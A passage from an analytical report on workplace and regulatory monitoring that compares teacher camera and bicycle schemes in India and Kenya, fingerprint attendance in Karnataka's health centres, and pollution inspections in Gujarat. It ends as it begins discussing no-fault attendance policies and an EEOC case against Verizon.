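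A teacher credited with only five days when five working days remain in the month can reach ten at most, so he will receive 500 rupees whatever he does. When the next month starts, his count returns to zero and each day again helps him towards extra pay. The camera records him in both months, so any fear of being seen to be absent should not change overnight. Teachers with ten days or fewer were 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of the new month than on the last day of the old one. Those with more than ten days showed no such increase.

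To go further, the researchers built a model of a teacher who decides each morning whether to go to work. If he has d days credited by day t, the probability that he goes is

Φ[EV(t+1, d+1) − EV(t+1, d) − μ].

EV is the value he expects from the rest of the month, including his pay, so the difference between the two EV terms is what one more credited day is worth to him. μ is the average value of a day off, minus any satisfaction he takes in teaching and any scolding he expects for staying away. The value of a day off varies from morning to morning, so Φ, the normal distribution function, converts the balance between these two values into a probability.

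The researchers fitted the model to the camera schools, then set the bonus to zero to predict how often the same teachers would have come without it. One of their preferred versions, which allows for two types of teacher and for reasons to stay at home that last several days, predicted 12.9 days a month. Teachers in the comparison schools actually worked 12.9 days, while those in the camera schools worked about 17. On this evidence, the bonus accounts for the whole difference, and daily recording had no separate effect.

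The match is this close partly because of which version of the model was chosen. The simplest version, which treats all teachers as alike, predicted 1.3 days, which is plainly wrong. Three other versions that the researchers also preferred predicted between 9.8 and 11.3 days. These predictions are too low, but they are not evidence that recording alone raised attendance either.

The result may not apply where a recorded absence has other consequences. Seva Mandir's teachers could see that the charity dismissed nobody, so they had little reason to fear a bad record in itself. *The fiscal cost of weak governance* (Muralidharan, Das and colleagues, 2017) found a strong correlation between more frequent monitoring and lower absence in government schools across India. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because districts that inspect more often may also be better run in other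 ways.

Duflo and colleagues also used their model to calculate that the charity could get the same 17 days of work for 22% less if it paid a bonus only for days above 21, at 75 rupees a day. This rule would be much harder on teachers with good excuses, because a teacher who was ill for a week would probably lose the entire bonus. It would also create more hard cases and more pressure to make exceptions, neither of which is in the model.

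### Bicycles for Kenyan preschool teachers

The Kenyan programme is known mainly through Banerjee and Duflo's account of an interim report that Michael Kremer and Daniel Chen wrote in 2001. ICS Africa, the African branch of a Dutch organisation, asked head teachers to record their preschool teachers' attendance. A teacher with a good record at the end of term would receive a bicycle. If she fell short, the school kept the money for the bicycle. The head teacher and the school committee could spend it as they liked, which gave the head teacher a reason to be strict.

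Every head teacher in the programme marked the preschool teacher present often enough to win the prize. On unannounced visits, the researchers found absence as high in these schools as in the comparison schools. Banerjee and Duflo suggested that head teachers either wanted to avoid an unpleasant confrontation or felt sorry for the teachers. They added that strictness would certainly have upset the teacher, while many parents might not have noticed or cared.

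This fits evidence from ordinary Kenyan primary schools, where about 20% of teachers were absent on a random visit. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, thought the most likely reason was that head teachers were reluctant to take on the burden of enforcing the rules. Every teacher in the bicycle programme won. Banerjee and Duflo do not give the number of preschools in the programme or a margin of error, so a modest effect on absence may have gone undetected.

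The head teachers in Kenya were supposed to record who was present, but they marked some absent teachers as present. They were reclassifying absences rather than granting exemptions, although this is often described as discretion. The register then determined who received a bicycle, just as the photographs determined pay in India. An auditor with only the registers would have judged the programme a complete success. Because the prize was all or nothing, a few false entries could win a teacher the bicycle.

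### Whether discretion made the difference

J-PAL's *Showing Up is the First Step* (2009) argues against supervisors' discretion by comparing the camera schools with the Kenyan preschools and the Udaipur nurses. It acknowledges that removing discretion sacrifices supervisors' local knowledge, such as whether the bridge to a village has collapsed. But the camera scheme and the Kenyan bicycle scheme differed in more than the supervisor's role.

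| | Cameras in India | Bicycles in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the record | A pupil with a date-stamping camera | The head teacher |
| Who applied the consequence | Seva Mandir, the teachers' employer | The head teacher, with an outside organisation's money |
| Form of the reward | 50 rupees for each day above ten | One bicycle for a good record over the term |
| Who gained from strictness | Seva Mandir, which wanted its schools open | The school, which kept the money for the bicycle |

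Differences in contract probably matter less here than in the comparison with the nurses. The Indian teachers had contracts renewable each year, and many qualified people wanted their jobs. The Kenyan preschool teachers were also local recruits and earned much less than regular teachers, so head teachers probably did not give them bicycles out of fear.

Other Kenyan programmes make it doubtful that a camera would have been enough to make the bicycle scheme work. ICS Africa also offered teachers prizes based on their school's results in district exams, so head teachers had no say in the awards. Test scores rose but attendance did not, because teachers held extra exam preparation sessions instead of coming to school more often. In another programme, parent committees in 36 schools each gave bicycles to the two best teachers and cutlery to two runners-up. The committees could not give every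 teacher a prize, but after a year absence was no lower than in the comparison schools.

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from Uganda, where Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues (2018), in *Pay For Locally Monitored Performance*, tested a system that relied on head teachers' reports. The reports determined teachers' bonuses in some schools and had no financial effect in others. The bonus raised actual attendance by 9 percentage points and reported attendance by 15. Some head teachers may have exaggerated, but teachers still came to work more often. One explanation is that filing a false report is risky for head teachers or troubles their conscience, and a teacher may find it easier to turn up than to ask for one every day.

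In a policy brief on the Ugandan study, IGC (2014), a research centre that works with governments in poorer countries, noted that reports by head teachers also cost less than cameras or punch cards and can give officials useful information for planning. It added that automated monitoring was expensive and open to sabotage, as the nurses in Udaipur had shown.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of discretion. To do that, an employer would have to put cameras in all its schools and let supervisors excuse absences in a random half of them. The Indian experiment compared cameras and attendance pay with a flat salary, and the Kenyan one compared a bicycle with no bicycle. Each comparison is sound, but the differences between the two programmes were not randomly assigned. The Kenyan case is good evidence that an incentive can fail when the person who keeps the only attendance record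 has to work alongside the teacher being recorded. It provides little evidence about supervisors who can excuse an absence but cannot alter the record.

J-PAL's claim that nobody could "excuse absences" in the camera schools also needs qualifying, because Seva Mandir examined the photographs, calculated the pay and could change the rules, so it could have excused its teachers at any time. Banerjee and Duflo recognised that even a mechanical system depends on an administration willing to keep applying it, perhaps against the resistance of its staff. The charity was willing to do this with its own teachers, but it could not make the health administration that employed the nurses equally willing.

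## Fingerprint attendance records in Karnataka's health centres

Karnataka is a state of 53 million people in southern India. Its health administration thought of the monitoring scheme itself, unlike in Udaipur, where the officials in charge of the nurses had not asked for one. The National Rural Health Mission, the department that leads the state's health services, designed the scheme in 2010, developed the software and raised the money before any researchers joined. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) evaluated the scheme with a randomised experiment.

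The scheme covered primary health centres, one tier above the Udaipur subcentres. Each had posts for a doctor, nurses, a laboratory technician and a pharmacist, and served about 18,000 people. On unannounced visits in July 2010, the researchers found 40% of doctors and 49% of other medical staff at work. Ten months later the figures were 32% and 45%. Fieldwork could not explain this much absence, because even a doctor who spent five days a month in the field and took two days' leave would have been at the centre 77% of the time. Staff signed a paper register, and someone who had been away for several days could fill in the missing signatures when they returned.

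### The readers, the leave rules and the limits on exemptions

A random draw assigned fingerprint readers to 140 of the 322 centres in five districts, and the other 182 kept their paper registers. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and when they left. At the end of each day a colleague sent the records by mobile phone to an office in Bengaluru, the state capital. The first district started in July 2011 and the other four that autumn. The researchers made seven rounds of unannounced visits up to November 2012. Senior officials feared that staff would resist a system that only tracked attendance, so they had it collect disease counts as well and named it a "disease surveillance system". One nurse called it the "Punch-in and Punch-out machine", and nobody used the disease counts for planning.

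The state used an existing penalty, under which staff were supposed to lose a day of leave for each day of unauthorised absence. The rules were decades old. Staff had 15 days of casual leave a year, which lapsed if unused. They could also accumulate up to 30 days of earned leave a year and exchange unused days for cash, so losing one of those days cost them money. Because the penalty applied to each day separately, a single exemption could not cancel a whole month's penalty, unlike in Udaipur.

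The state also tried to learn from Udaipur. *Deal with the Devil* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2014), the working paper on the Karnataka experiment, reports that the state took many steps to restrict supervisors' discretion. A doctor could have up to five exempt days a month for work outside the centre, a staff nurse two and everyone else three. The centre's doctor approved these days, including his own. The sub-district health officer, who oversaw the centres in the area, had to approve any days beyond the limit.

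The state repeatedly told these officers that extra exemptions should be rare. The officers entered each exemption in the system, where senior officials could see it. A district health officer was supposed to review their pattern of approvals, and an official in Bengaluru was supposed to monitor the district officers. In Udaipur, by contrast, the district office kept no list of exempt days.

### Exemptions that everyone could see

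The sub-district officers approved almost every request. They refused only junior staff, and only in obvious cases of misconduct, such as an absence of several weeks.

In the comparison centres, doctors were present on 31% of visits, or about nine days in a 30-day month. Five exempt days and one day of casual leave would cover only six of the remaining 21 days, leaving about 15 to explain. The monthly limit was therefore tight enough to matter, and an average doctor could avoid a penalty only if the officer granted many more exemptions or nobody deducted leave. These figures are rough, because the visitors also counted doctors who had gone home early as absent.

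Making exemptions visible to superiors did not restrain the officers, because nobody above them acted on what the system showed. An officer who refused a request could expect complaints from the staff and no benefit to his own career. He also had no power to discipline anyone, since only the district health officer could act against a nurse and only the department's headquarters could act against a doctor. Every centre with a reader had the same reporting rules, so the experiment did not test visibility separately, and officers might have approved even more requests in private. But the case does show that recording exemptions is not enough when reviewers, like approvers, are reluctant to enforce the rules.

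The director of the Mission tried to put pressure on the officers in three video conferences with the whole group. He reproached them for poor attendance at their centres and reminded them to make sure staff used the readers and reported their leave. The officers apologised profusely and promised to follow up immediately. Dhaliwal and Hanna compared daily fingerprint records before and after the three calls and found no systematic rise in attendance.

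### Why nobody lost any leave

Even where an officer had not granted an exemption, deducting leave took a long series of steps:

1. Officials in Bengaluru worked out the shortfall from the fingerprints, the exemptions and the leave already taken.
2. The employee received a "show cause notice", a memo asking for an explanation.
3. The sub-district officer considered the reply. If he rejected it, he told the centre's doctor, who kept the records of casual leave, to deduct the days from there first.
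4. Once the casual leave had run out, the officer had to send a second written notice and wait for another reply before he could touch earned leave.
5. If he rejected that reply too, he sent a reasoned request to the Director of Health and Family Welfare, who was outside the Mission.
6. If the Director agreed, the request went to the Accountant General's office, a different department again, which kept the records of earned leave.

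The penalty lapsed if anyone in this chain did nothing. The officer also had more chances to excuse an absence, because accepting a reply to the second notice meant granting an exemption. The steps existed so that employees could answer an accusation before losing anything. They applied to every civil servant in the state, so the Mission could not shorten them for its own scheme.

In practice, the sub-district officers made no real effort to deduct leave. The centre's doctor had received the previous month's attendance report on only 53% of visits. In the last three months of the study, 7% of doctors in the monitored centres had issued a show cause notice for any reason, compared with 9% in the others. The leave accounts had been updated from the attendance report on 47% of visits, which is hard to reconcile with this lack of effort, but these updates may have mostly recorded leave that staff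 had taken officially.

The state also let its other incentives lapse. It had announced certificates for the best attendance, but none of the awards at the annual Doctors' Day in 2012 used the fingerprint data. It had also promised one employee in each centre 500 rupees a month to look after the equipment, minus 50 rupees for every day the equipment did not work. In the first year the state paid everyone in full, without deductions, and in the second it paid irregularly. The equipment was working on 66% of visits.

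Some of this was due to disorganisation. At one point the government forgot to pay its phone bill, which shut the system down for a while. But there was also reluctance to penalise staff from the beginning. At one of the first training sessions, a programme officer from headquarters told staff that she was unwilling to dock their leave or pay for not complying.

Strict enforcement would also have been difficult because the fingerprint records were poor. In 43% of cases where a visitor found an employee at work, the employee had given no fingerprint that day. Deductions based on the reader alone would have punished many people who had come to work. Staff would presumably have scanned more carefully if their leave had depended on it, but they could not have scanned on days when the equipment was broken. There were also errors in the other direction. In about 7% of cases where the visitor did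 not find the employee, the reader had recorded at least five and a half hours of attendance.

### Who came to work more often

Attendance still rose. The table gives the results of unannounced visits, which did not depend on the fingerprint readers. The differences control for earlier attendance and sub-district.

| Staff | Present in comparison centres | Difference in monitored centres, in percentage points (standard error) |
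|---|---|---|
| All staff | 39.6% | 3.4 (1.4) |
| All medical staff | 37.3% | 5.5 (1.7) |
| Doctors | 30.9% | 1.4 (2.6) |
| Nurses, laboratory technicians and pharmacists | 40.1% | 7.3 (1.9) |
| At least one doctor or nurse in the centre | 57.3% | 1.1 (3.8) |

The commonly quoted increase of about 15% in medical staff attendance is a rise of 5.5 percentage points on a base of 37.3%. Well over half of the medical staff were still absent at any given moment. The increase came from the junior medical staff, whose attendance rose by 18%.

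The effect on doctors varied during the day, which the overall result does not show. Between 9 and 10 am, doctors in the monitored centres were 13 percentage points more likely to be present than those in the comparison centres, and junior staff were 18 points more likely. Later in the day there was no clear difference for either group. Doctors in the monitored centres were less likely to be present around midday and in the early afternoon, but chance could explain this. Some doctors may have arrived earlier to scan their thumbs and then left earlier. Nurses told the researchers that the scheme had made them catch earlier buses.

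Attendance rose, but a patient who arrived at a monitored centre at a random time was hardly more likely to find a doctor or nurse there. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Dhaliwal and Hanna inferred that nurses had added hours mainly when the doctor was also present and could notice their absence.

The researchers suggested that nurses came more often because they did not want their superiors to see them as delinquent. Nurses also had more to lose than doctors. Almost all the nursing students they interviewed preferred government jobs, which offered better pay, more security and more reasonable hours than private ones. The teachers in Seva Mandir's camera schools seem to have responded only to money, but a government nurse might worry about her reputation for years.

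Monitoring had some effect although hardly anyone was penalised, but the threat of a penalty may have contributed. The state had said that it would deduct leave, and it had told staff in all 322 centres that the system would cover everyone the following year. Staff could not know at first that the state would rarely carry out its threat. The effect was fairly constant for ten months and then seemed to shrink as the programme wound down, perhaps because staff had gradually stopped believing in the penalties. However, the decline is small enough to be due to chance, and the head of the Mission had also changed by then.

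### Effects on births

To find out whether patients benefited, the researchers interviewed women in four of the five districts who had recently given birth. Babies in the areas around monitored centres weighed 67 grams more on average than those in the comparison areas. In the comparison areas, 17.7% of babies weighed 2,500 grams or less, the usual definition of low birth weight. The share around monitored centres was 4.6 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter.

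Both estimates are only about 1.7 times their standard errors, and mothers reported most of the birth weights themselves. One plausible reason for any improvement is that the share of women receiving the recommended iron and folic acid tablets rose by 11 percentage points from 39%. But the increase in birth weight is larger than would be expected from earlier research on such tablets. Nurses may also have improved other parts of their care, or chance may have inflated the estimate.

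Some of the changes were unwelcome. Women in the monitored areas were less likely to give birth at a primary health centre and more likely to go to a large public or private hospital. This may be because nurses referred risky pregnancies more carefully, but doctors may also have steered patients towards their private practices. Deliveries cost more, including at the centres themselves, and women knew of about 7% fewer of the state benefits they were entitled to. Dhaliwal and Hanna thought some staff might have been making up for the burden of being monitored by overcharging patients or keeping the patients' benefits.

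The 2014 working paper has the same main figures for attendance and birth weight as the published version but draws stronger conclusions from them. It describes a "large effect on birth outcomes", while the published version claims that some outcomes improved. In the working paper, Dhaliwal and Hanna also reported that the scheme raised doctors' attendance considerably where the village council had not heard of it and had no effect where the council had. They left this result out of the published version, so it is poor evidence that doctors responded to the fingerprint readers.

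### Capture, or the price of keeping staff

One explanation for the leniency is capture, in which officials come to serve the people they oversee instead of the public. The sub-district officers fit this description fairly well. The 15 officers interviewed expected doctors to be present only 16 days a month, or about 54% of the time, but expected nurses and other medical staff to be present 23 or 24 days. When the officers ranked the centres in their area from best to worst, their rankings were unrelated to attendance.

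The officials had a serious argument, however. At the start of the study, 20% of the centres had a vacant doctor's post, and the private sector was competing for the same doctors. Most of the medical students the researchers interviewed preferred private work, and those who preferred government jobs mentioned light monitoring as an attraction. The official hours were six full days a week and a half day on Sunday, which local supervisors considered unreasonable and blamed on politicians who wanted to please voters. In the working paper, Dhaliwal and Hanna described the result as an "implicit deal" in which the state tolerates absence and private practice to keep staff in rural posts.

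The monitoring made staff less satisfied, even without penalties. In the comparison centres, 69% of doctors and nurses were satisfied with their weekly holidays, and the share was 11 percentage points lower in the monitored centres. Doctors were also less satisfied with their authority to run the centre. Recruitment of junior medical staff suffered too. New arrivals made up 17% of these staff in the comparison centres, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower in the monitored centres. Junior staff in the monitored centres were no more likely to leave.

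Monitored centres had slightly fewer junior staff, but higher attendance more than made up for the difference. An average comparison centre employed 3.2 junior staff, of whom 40.3%, including newcomers, were present at a given moment, or 1.29 people. A monitored centre employed about 3.1, of whom roughly 46.7% were present, or 1.44 people. Patients at monitored centres therefore had about 12% more junior staff available. Recruitment might also have suffered less in a statewide scheme, because new nurses in the experiment could avoid the fingerprint readers by choosing an unmonitored centre nearby.

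The experiment does not show how many doctors would have resigned if the rules had been enforced. Monitoring had no clear effect on how many joined or left, but nobody enforced the rules against them. Suppose enforcement had raised the attendance of the remaining doctors from 31% to 54%, the level that the sub-district officers expected. The total time that doctors spent at the centres would then have increased unless more than about 43% of them had left and not been replaced. Even if the total had increased, villages that lost their only doctor would have been worse off.

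The retention argument differs from the sympathy for individual cases that Kydland and Prescott warn against, because even a government that could bind itself in advance would consider the doctors who might resign. But that government would have reason to write a looser rule and enforce it. The state did this in part when it raised the doctors' allowance from three exempt days to five while designing the programme, since the change was public and had a limit. But it also approved almost every request above five days, with no limit and without requiring anything in return. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggested giving doctors a shorter working week on condition that they actually worked it.

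The need to retain staff also does little to explain why nurses kept their leave, since many people wanted their jobs. The long procedure and the officers' wish to avoid complaints are more likely reasons.

### From the fingerprint pilot to the plans of 2026

After seeing the final results, senior officials decided not to extend the programme and wound it down. They acknowledged that politicians and bureaucrats at every level were unable or unwilling to enforce the penalties. Installing fingerprint readers in every centre would have cost money without fixing this enforcement problem.

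Karnataka returned to the problem in February 2026, when the health department announced that it would calculate government doctors' pay from the days and hours for which an app had verified their presence (Annapurna, 2026, *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*). The app would recognise the doctor's face, track the phone's location and flag any unauthorised departure from the hospital. The Hans India's *Doctors’ salaries to be linked to facial attendance* reported complaints that doctors had been registering attendance on the existing biometric systems and then leaving for private hospitals. It added that the department had not yet announced a timetable.

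By mid-October there was no public sign that the link to pay had taken effect. According to Hindustan Times' *K'taka makes night-time attendance mandatory for govt employees at designated headquarters* (2026), an order of 17 October requires doctors in primary health centres and sub-district hospitals to register their attendance through an app called Kartavya after 9 p.m. every day, from within the town or village where they are posted. The requirement is a pilot due to start on 1 November 2026. Doctors are exempt if they are on approved leave, are on authorised duty elsewhere or have permission to be away.

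The new arrangement is much like the old one. The New Indian Express' *Government doctors across Karnataka must mark attendance at 9 pm* reported that doctors must enter the reason for each exemption in the app and that senior health officials will review the reports monthly. Any punishment will again follow the civil service rules, so someone must decide to start it. The first known response to cheating on the new system was mild. Prajavani's *ಆಸ್ಪತ್ರೆಗೆ ಬಾರದೆ ವೈದ್ಯರ ಕಳ್ಳ ಹಾಜರಿ* reported that 84 doctors and other staff of the state's separate department for traditional medicine had received warning notices for falsifying their attendance.

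The state has set much stricter rules for workers with less job security. Under a separate circular, contract and outsourced workers in all departments must use the same app from 1 December 2026. Hindustan Times reported that from 1 January 2027, the officers who pay them must not release any money without an attendance record in the app. ETV Bharat (2026), reporting on the same circular in Kannada, added that heads of department will be personally responsible for any lapse. If nobody does anything, a contract worker with no record goes unpaid, whereas a permanent doctor with no record is still paid. If the app misses people who are at work as often as the fingerprint readers did, many contract workers will lose pay they have earned.

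## Pollution inspections in Gujarat, where discretion helped

The health officials in Udaipur and Karnataka used their discretion after an absence was recorded. Pollution officials in the western Indian state of Gujarat also use theirs earlier, when they choose which factories to inspect. An experiment with these inspections provides strong evidence that discretion can improve compliance monitoring. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) estimated that inspections directed by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

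### How the regulator inspects and punishes

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates more than 20,000 plants through 19 regional offices. A 2014 working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describes its procedures. In each region, an officer decides where to send the inspection teams. A team looks over the plant and often takes air or water samples for the Board's laboratory. Officers in the region and at head office then read the results and decide whether to leave the plant alone, inspect it again, warn it or punish it. The Board can order a plant to install equipment or post a bank guarantee, and it can close the plant by having its water or electricity cut off. The median closure lasted 24 days.

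The rules required a visit every 90 days to large and medium-sized plants in the most polluting industries, and one a year to small ones. The Board was short of staff and made only about half of these visits, so regional officers had to choose which plants to inspect. Routine visits made up 35% of the Board's inspections, and most of the others dealt with permits or followed up earlier violations.

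### An experiment with random visits

The researchers selected 960 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential in three regions of Gujarat. From mid-2009 to mid-2011, a random half of them received extra inspections. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was due one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. New teams of one retired Board scientist and one serving engineer worked through a random list of plants every morning.

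Regional officers still sent their own teams wherever they liked, so they lost discretion only over the added visits. The penalties did not change. Duflo and colleagues explain in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) that nobody told the officials who decided on penalties which reports came from the experiment. The Board's records also showed no sign that these officials treated the two groups differently when the inspection findings were the same.

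The table gives the working paper's results from the Board's records. The figures cover about two years unless stated otherwise.

| Outcome | Comparison plants | Plants with extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Share of plants with any reading above the legal limit | 34% | 55% |
| Citations for violations, per 100 plants | 15 | 35 |
| Warnings of closure, per 100 plants | 9 | 17 |
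| Closure orders, per 100 plants | 16 | 20 |
| Disconnections of water or electricity, per 100 plants | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Plants with a reading above five times the limit, first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants with a reading above ten times the limit, first year | 12 | 10 |

The extra visits uncovered many more violations and led to many more letters, but they did not clearly increase severe penalties. The differences in closure orders and disconnections are small enough to be due to chance.

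At the end of the experiment, independent teams, mainly from local university engineering departments, took pollution readings. In the comparison group, 61% of readings were within the limit. The extra inspections raised this share by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so this slight improvement is uncertain. Average pollution fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could also be due to chance.

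These estimates apply to plants outside an environmental audit reform that the researchers were testing at the same time in part of the sample. Among plants in the reform, the estimated effect of extra inspections on compliance was almost exactly zero, although this estimate is imprecise. The 61% figure also overstates compliance, because each plant had readings for several pollutants and only about 10% of plants met the limit on every reading.

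### Why the random visits changed so little

The Board largely reserves its severe penalties for plants that pollute at least five times the limit. The extra visits found almost no more of these plants, so they barely raised the risk of closure. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, argues that an average plant would escape punishment even if the Board inspected it every day. Most plants already had the required equipment, and it worked, but running it cost money. The small gain in compliance came from plants that moved from just above the limit to just below it.

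Random visits probably found so few new extreme polluters because regional officers already knew about many of them. The small number also suggests that officers were not colluding with the worst polluters by staying away from them, since random visits should then have found many plants that the Board had missed. The test is incomplete, however, because a short visit can miss heavy pollution at other times, and the study did not measure bribery.

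The independent readings are more direct evidence of what the officers knew. The researchers did not share these readings with the Board. Even so, in the following year, comparison plants with readings above five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections (standard error 0.33) than those within the limit, after controlling for plant type and the Board's own recent readings. The average for the whole group was about 1.4 inspections. The officers therefore seem to have had information that was not in their measurements. The study does not identify this information, but one possible source is public complaints, which prompted some inspections.

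### How the researchers put a value on discretion

The experiment increased the number of visits to plants and assigned the added visits at random. It had no group in which regional officers chose where the same number of extra visits went, so the researchers used a model to estimate what would have happened if officers had chosen.

One part of the model covers what happens after an inspection. The researchers sorted the Board's files into 7,423 chains of events, each starting with an inspection and ending when the Board takes no further action against the plant. Nobody had recorded what a closure costs a plant, so the researchers inferred the cost from how readily plants bought equipment to avoid one. In the working paper's baseline version, a punishment cost about $40,000, which is between one and two months' profit for an average plant if profits are a tenth of sales.

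Another part deals with the plant's decision to run its equipment. Let c be the yearly cost of running it and I the number of inspections the plant expects in a year. V(P) is the expected cost to the plant of everything that follows an inspection when pollution is P. Pollution is P₀ with the equipment off and P₁ with it on. The plant runs the equipment if

c < I × [V(P₀) − V(P₁)].

More inspections therefore have little effect on a plant that would save little in penalties by cleaning up. Running the equipment reduces pollution by about half according to the model, but this estimate has a wide margin of error.

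The last part of the model describes how the regulator allocates inspections. After accounting for a few characteristics of the plant and whether its equipment is running, the model splits the remaining variation in pollution into u₁, which the regulator can see, and u₂, which it can't. The regulator has a fixed number of inspections and sends more of them to plants with a high u₁ to reduce pollution as much as possible. The researchers could estimate the size of u₁ because only pollution that the regulator can see should affect where it sends inspectors.

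They then found that the regulator's allocation of visits produced three times the abatement of a random allocation of the same number. Visits to dirty plants have more effect because their owners have more to fear from an inspection and the plants have more pollution to remove. Halving the emissions of a plant at eight times the limit removes four times the legal amount, compared with only 0.6 times for a plant at 1.2 times the limit. But the regulator misses some moderately dirty plants that could run their equipment cheaply, because it concentrates on the dirtiest ones.

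The regulator allocates inspections very unequally. In the model, half of the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants it expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. Inspection records show a similar spread. During the experiment, 44% of comparison plants received fewer than one inspection a year and some received nine, even though the researchers had selected all of them for their high pollution potential.

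The threefold difference is less certain than a direct experimental result because it depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and the regulator behave. For example, plants in the model respond to the true frequency of inspections, but nobody had told the actual plants that inspections would increase. When surveyed about 2010, plants with extra inspections reported 0.7 more visits than comparison plants, but had actually received about 1.7 more. Random inspections might have had more effect if the Board had announced the increase.

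The working paper instead measured how much an average inspection cost a plant in penalties and new equipment. This was $2,650 in the comparison group and $1,340 in the group with extra inspections. The comparison also favours discretion, but part of the gap may arise because additional visits achieve less than the first few. Duflo and colleagues also acknowledged that a cost to the plant is not the same as a benefit to the public. The published version's estimate of abatement is therefore more useful, even though it relies more heavily on the model.

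### How little the regulator knew

Discretion was valuable even though the regulator's information was poor. In the model, the part of pollution that the regulator can see has a standard deviation of 0.11, and the part it cannot see has one of 0.87. The visible share of the variance is therefore

0.11² / (0.11² + 0.87²) ≈ 0.016,

or less than 2%. The regulator can also use facts such as the plant's location, which the model counts separately, but most of the difference between one plant and another remains hidden from it.

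Such a weak signal can still be useful when inspections are scarce and violations are very unequal. With fewer than two visits per plant to distribute each year, even a slightly better guess about which plants are worst prevents many wasted trips. In the supplement, Duflo and colleagues simulated how a regulator should respond to better information. When it could see only 15% of the variation in pollution, the best policy was to concentrate heavily on the few plants that looked dirtiest. When it could see 60%, it did better to spread its visits more widely, because it could then trust a signal that a plant was moderately dirty. Ten visits to one plant and none to its neighbour may therefore be a sensible response to poor information, so they don't show that the regulator knows its plants well.

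The Board knew so little partly because it took few measurements. During the two years of the experiment, inspectors took a pollution reading at only 38% of the comparison plants. At those plants, the Board had to judge a whole year of emissions from a couple of checks lasting about half an hour.

Private audits should have filled this gap, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit when the true level was usually higher. Once the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the reports became more accurate and plants reduced their pollution. According to J-PAL's *Mejorando las Regulaciones de Polución Industrial en India*, the average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations and came from the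 dirtiest plants. This is about twice the uncertain reduction from doubling inspections. The comparison is rough because the audit requirement covered only some of the plants, but it suggests that the Board gained more from accurate records than from additional random visits.

### Whether to punish a recorded breach

The Board also had discretion over what to do once a reading showed that a plant had broken the law. The experiment did not vary this discretion, but the records show how officials used it. The Board took no further action about 85% of the time when a plant's latest reading was within the limit, and about 70% of the time when it was more than five times the limit. In these figures, a case generally counts as closed if nothing followed within 60 days. Most of this leniency was non-execution, meaning that the breach stayed on file and was neither excused nor penalized.

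The Board was harder on plants that remained under scrutiny. The working paper estimated that a plant that had done nothing after a repeat inspection had a 31% chance of being punished if its last reading was above five times the limit, and a 14.5% chance if the inspectors had taken no reading. The Board closed about 3% of plants more than once during the experiment, and closed one five times. So it did impose serious penalties, unlike the health officials in Karnataka. It may have helped that the teams who met plant managers did not decide on the punishment, although the study did not test this.

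There is a reasonable case for reserving closure for extreme violators, since a closed plant loses production even though its emissions may have been only slightly above the limit. In the comparison group, plants bore about 57 cents in penalties for every dollar they spent on abatement equipment. Duflo and colleagues considered the Board's pattern of penalties rational given its limited resources, but found no evidence that it was the best possible.

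The leniency also weakened the legal limit. Plants that expect to stay open even if they pollute at several times the limit have little reason to run their equipment. Kydland and Prescott described this effect on earlier behaviour. The researchers compared the Board's policy to deterring speeding by impounding the car of one in every hundred drivers caught over the limit. The penalty is harsh but unlikely, and in practice only the most reckless drivers need to worry about it.

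This leniency probably explains part of the value of discretion in choosing which plants to inspect. The random visits found many ordinary breaches, but these rarely led to heavy penalties. If each breach had brought a modest but certain charge, the same visits would have given many more plants a reason to clean up. Choosing the dirtiest plants might then have had less of an advantage. To test this, the Board would have had to punish every recorded breach at a random half of the plants.

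The researchers favoured milder and more certain penalties, such as a tax on emissions or a system of tradable permits. Either would require better measurements, which could come from sensors that send continuous readings to the regulator. But the existing limits refer to samples that inspectors take in person, so it was unclear whether the Board could penalise a plant based on a sensor reading.

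## Penalties without exceptions at Verizon and in Australia's Robodebt scheme

The researchers in Gujarat favoured mild penalties that reliably follow each recorded breach. Such penalties can still do a lot of harm if the record is wrong, or if people break the rule for reasons beyond their control. The American telephone company Verizon disciplined employees for absences caused by their disabilities, according to the federal agency that sued it in 2011. In Australia, the welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often for debts that did not exist.

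### Counting absences without asking why

Many American employers have a "no-fault" attendance policy. *Employment Law Update*, a newsletter from the law firm Gordon Feinblatt, explains that absences count under such a policy regardless of the reason, and that employees who accumulate a set number face increasingly serious discipline and eventually lose their jobs.

Such a policy leaves supervisors little room for favouritism and lets employees keep their illnesses private. The first few absences have little or no effect, so someone who has one bad week does not risk a serious penalty. The same was true under the nurses' rule in Udaipur.

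But this kind of allowance protects only people with occasional misfortunes. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees dismisses anyone who is absent more than eight times a year. Nearly everyone misses two or three days a year. Ten people skip work about once a month because they feel like it, and another ten miss a day a month for medical treatment. The company dismisses all 20, so half of those who lose their jobs had a good excuse, even though the ten patients account for less than 5% of all absences. The people with the most absences include both the least reliable employees and the sickest, and the company can't distinguish between them by counting absences.

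### The case against Verizon

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. It sued Verizon and several of its subsidiaries on 5 July 2011, and the parties settled the next day, according to the law firm Mintz (2011). The case concerned the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make "reasonable accommodations" unless doing so would cause them undue hardship. These accommodations are changes to a job or its rules that allow a disabled person to work.

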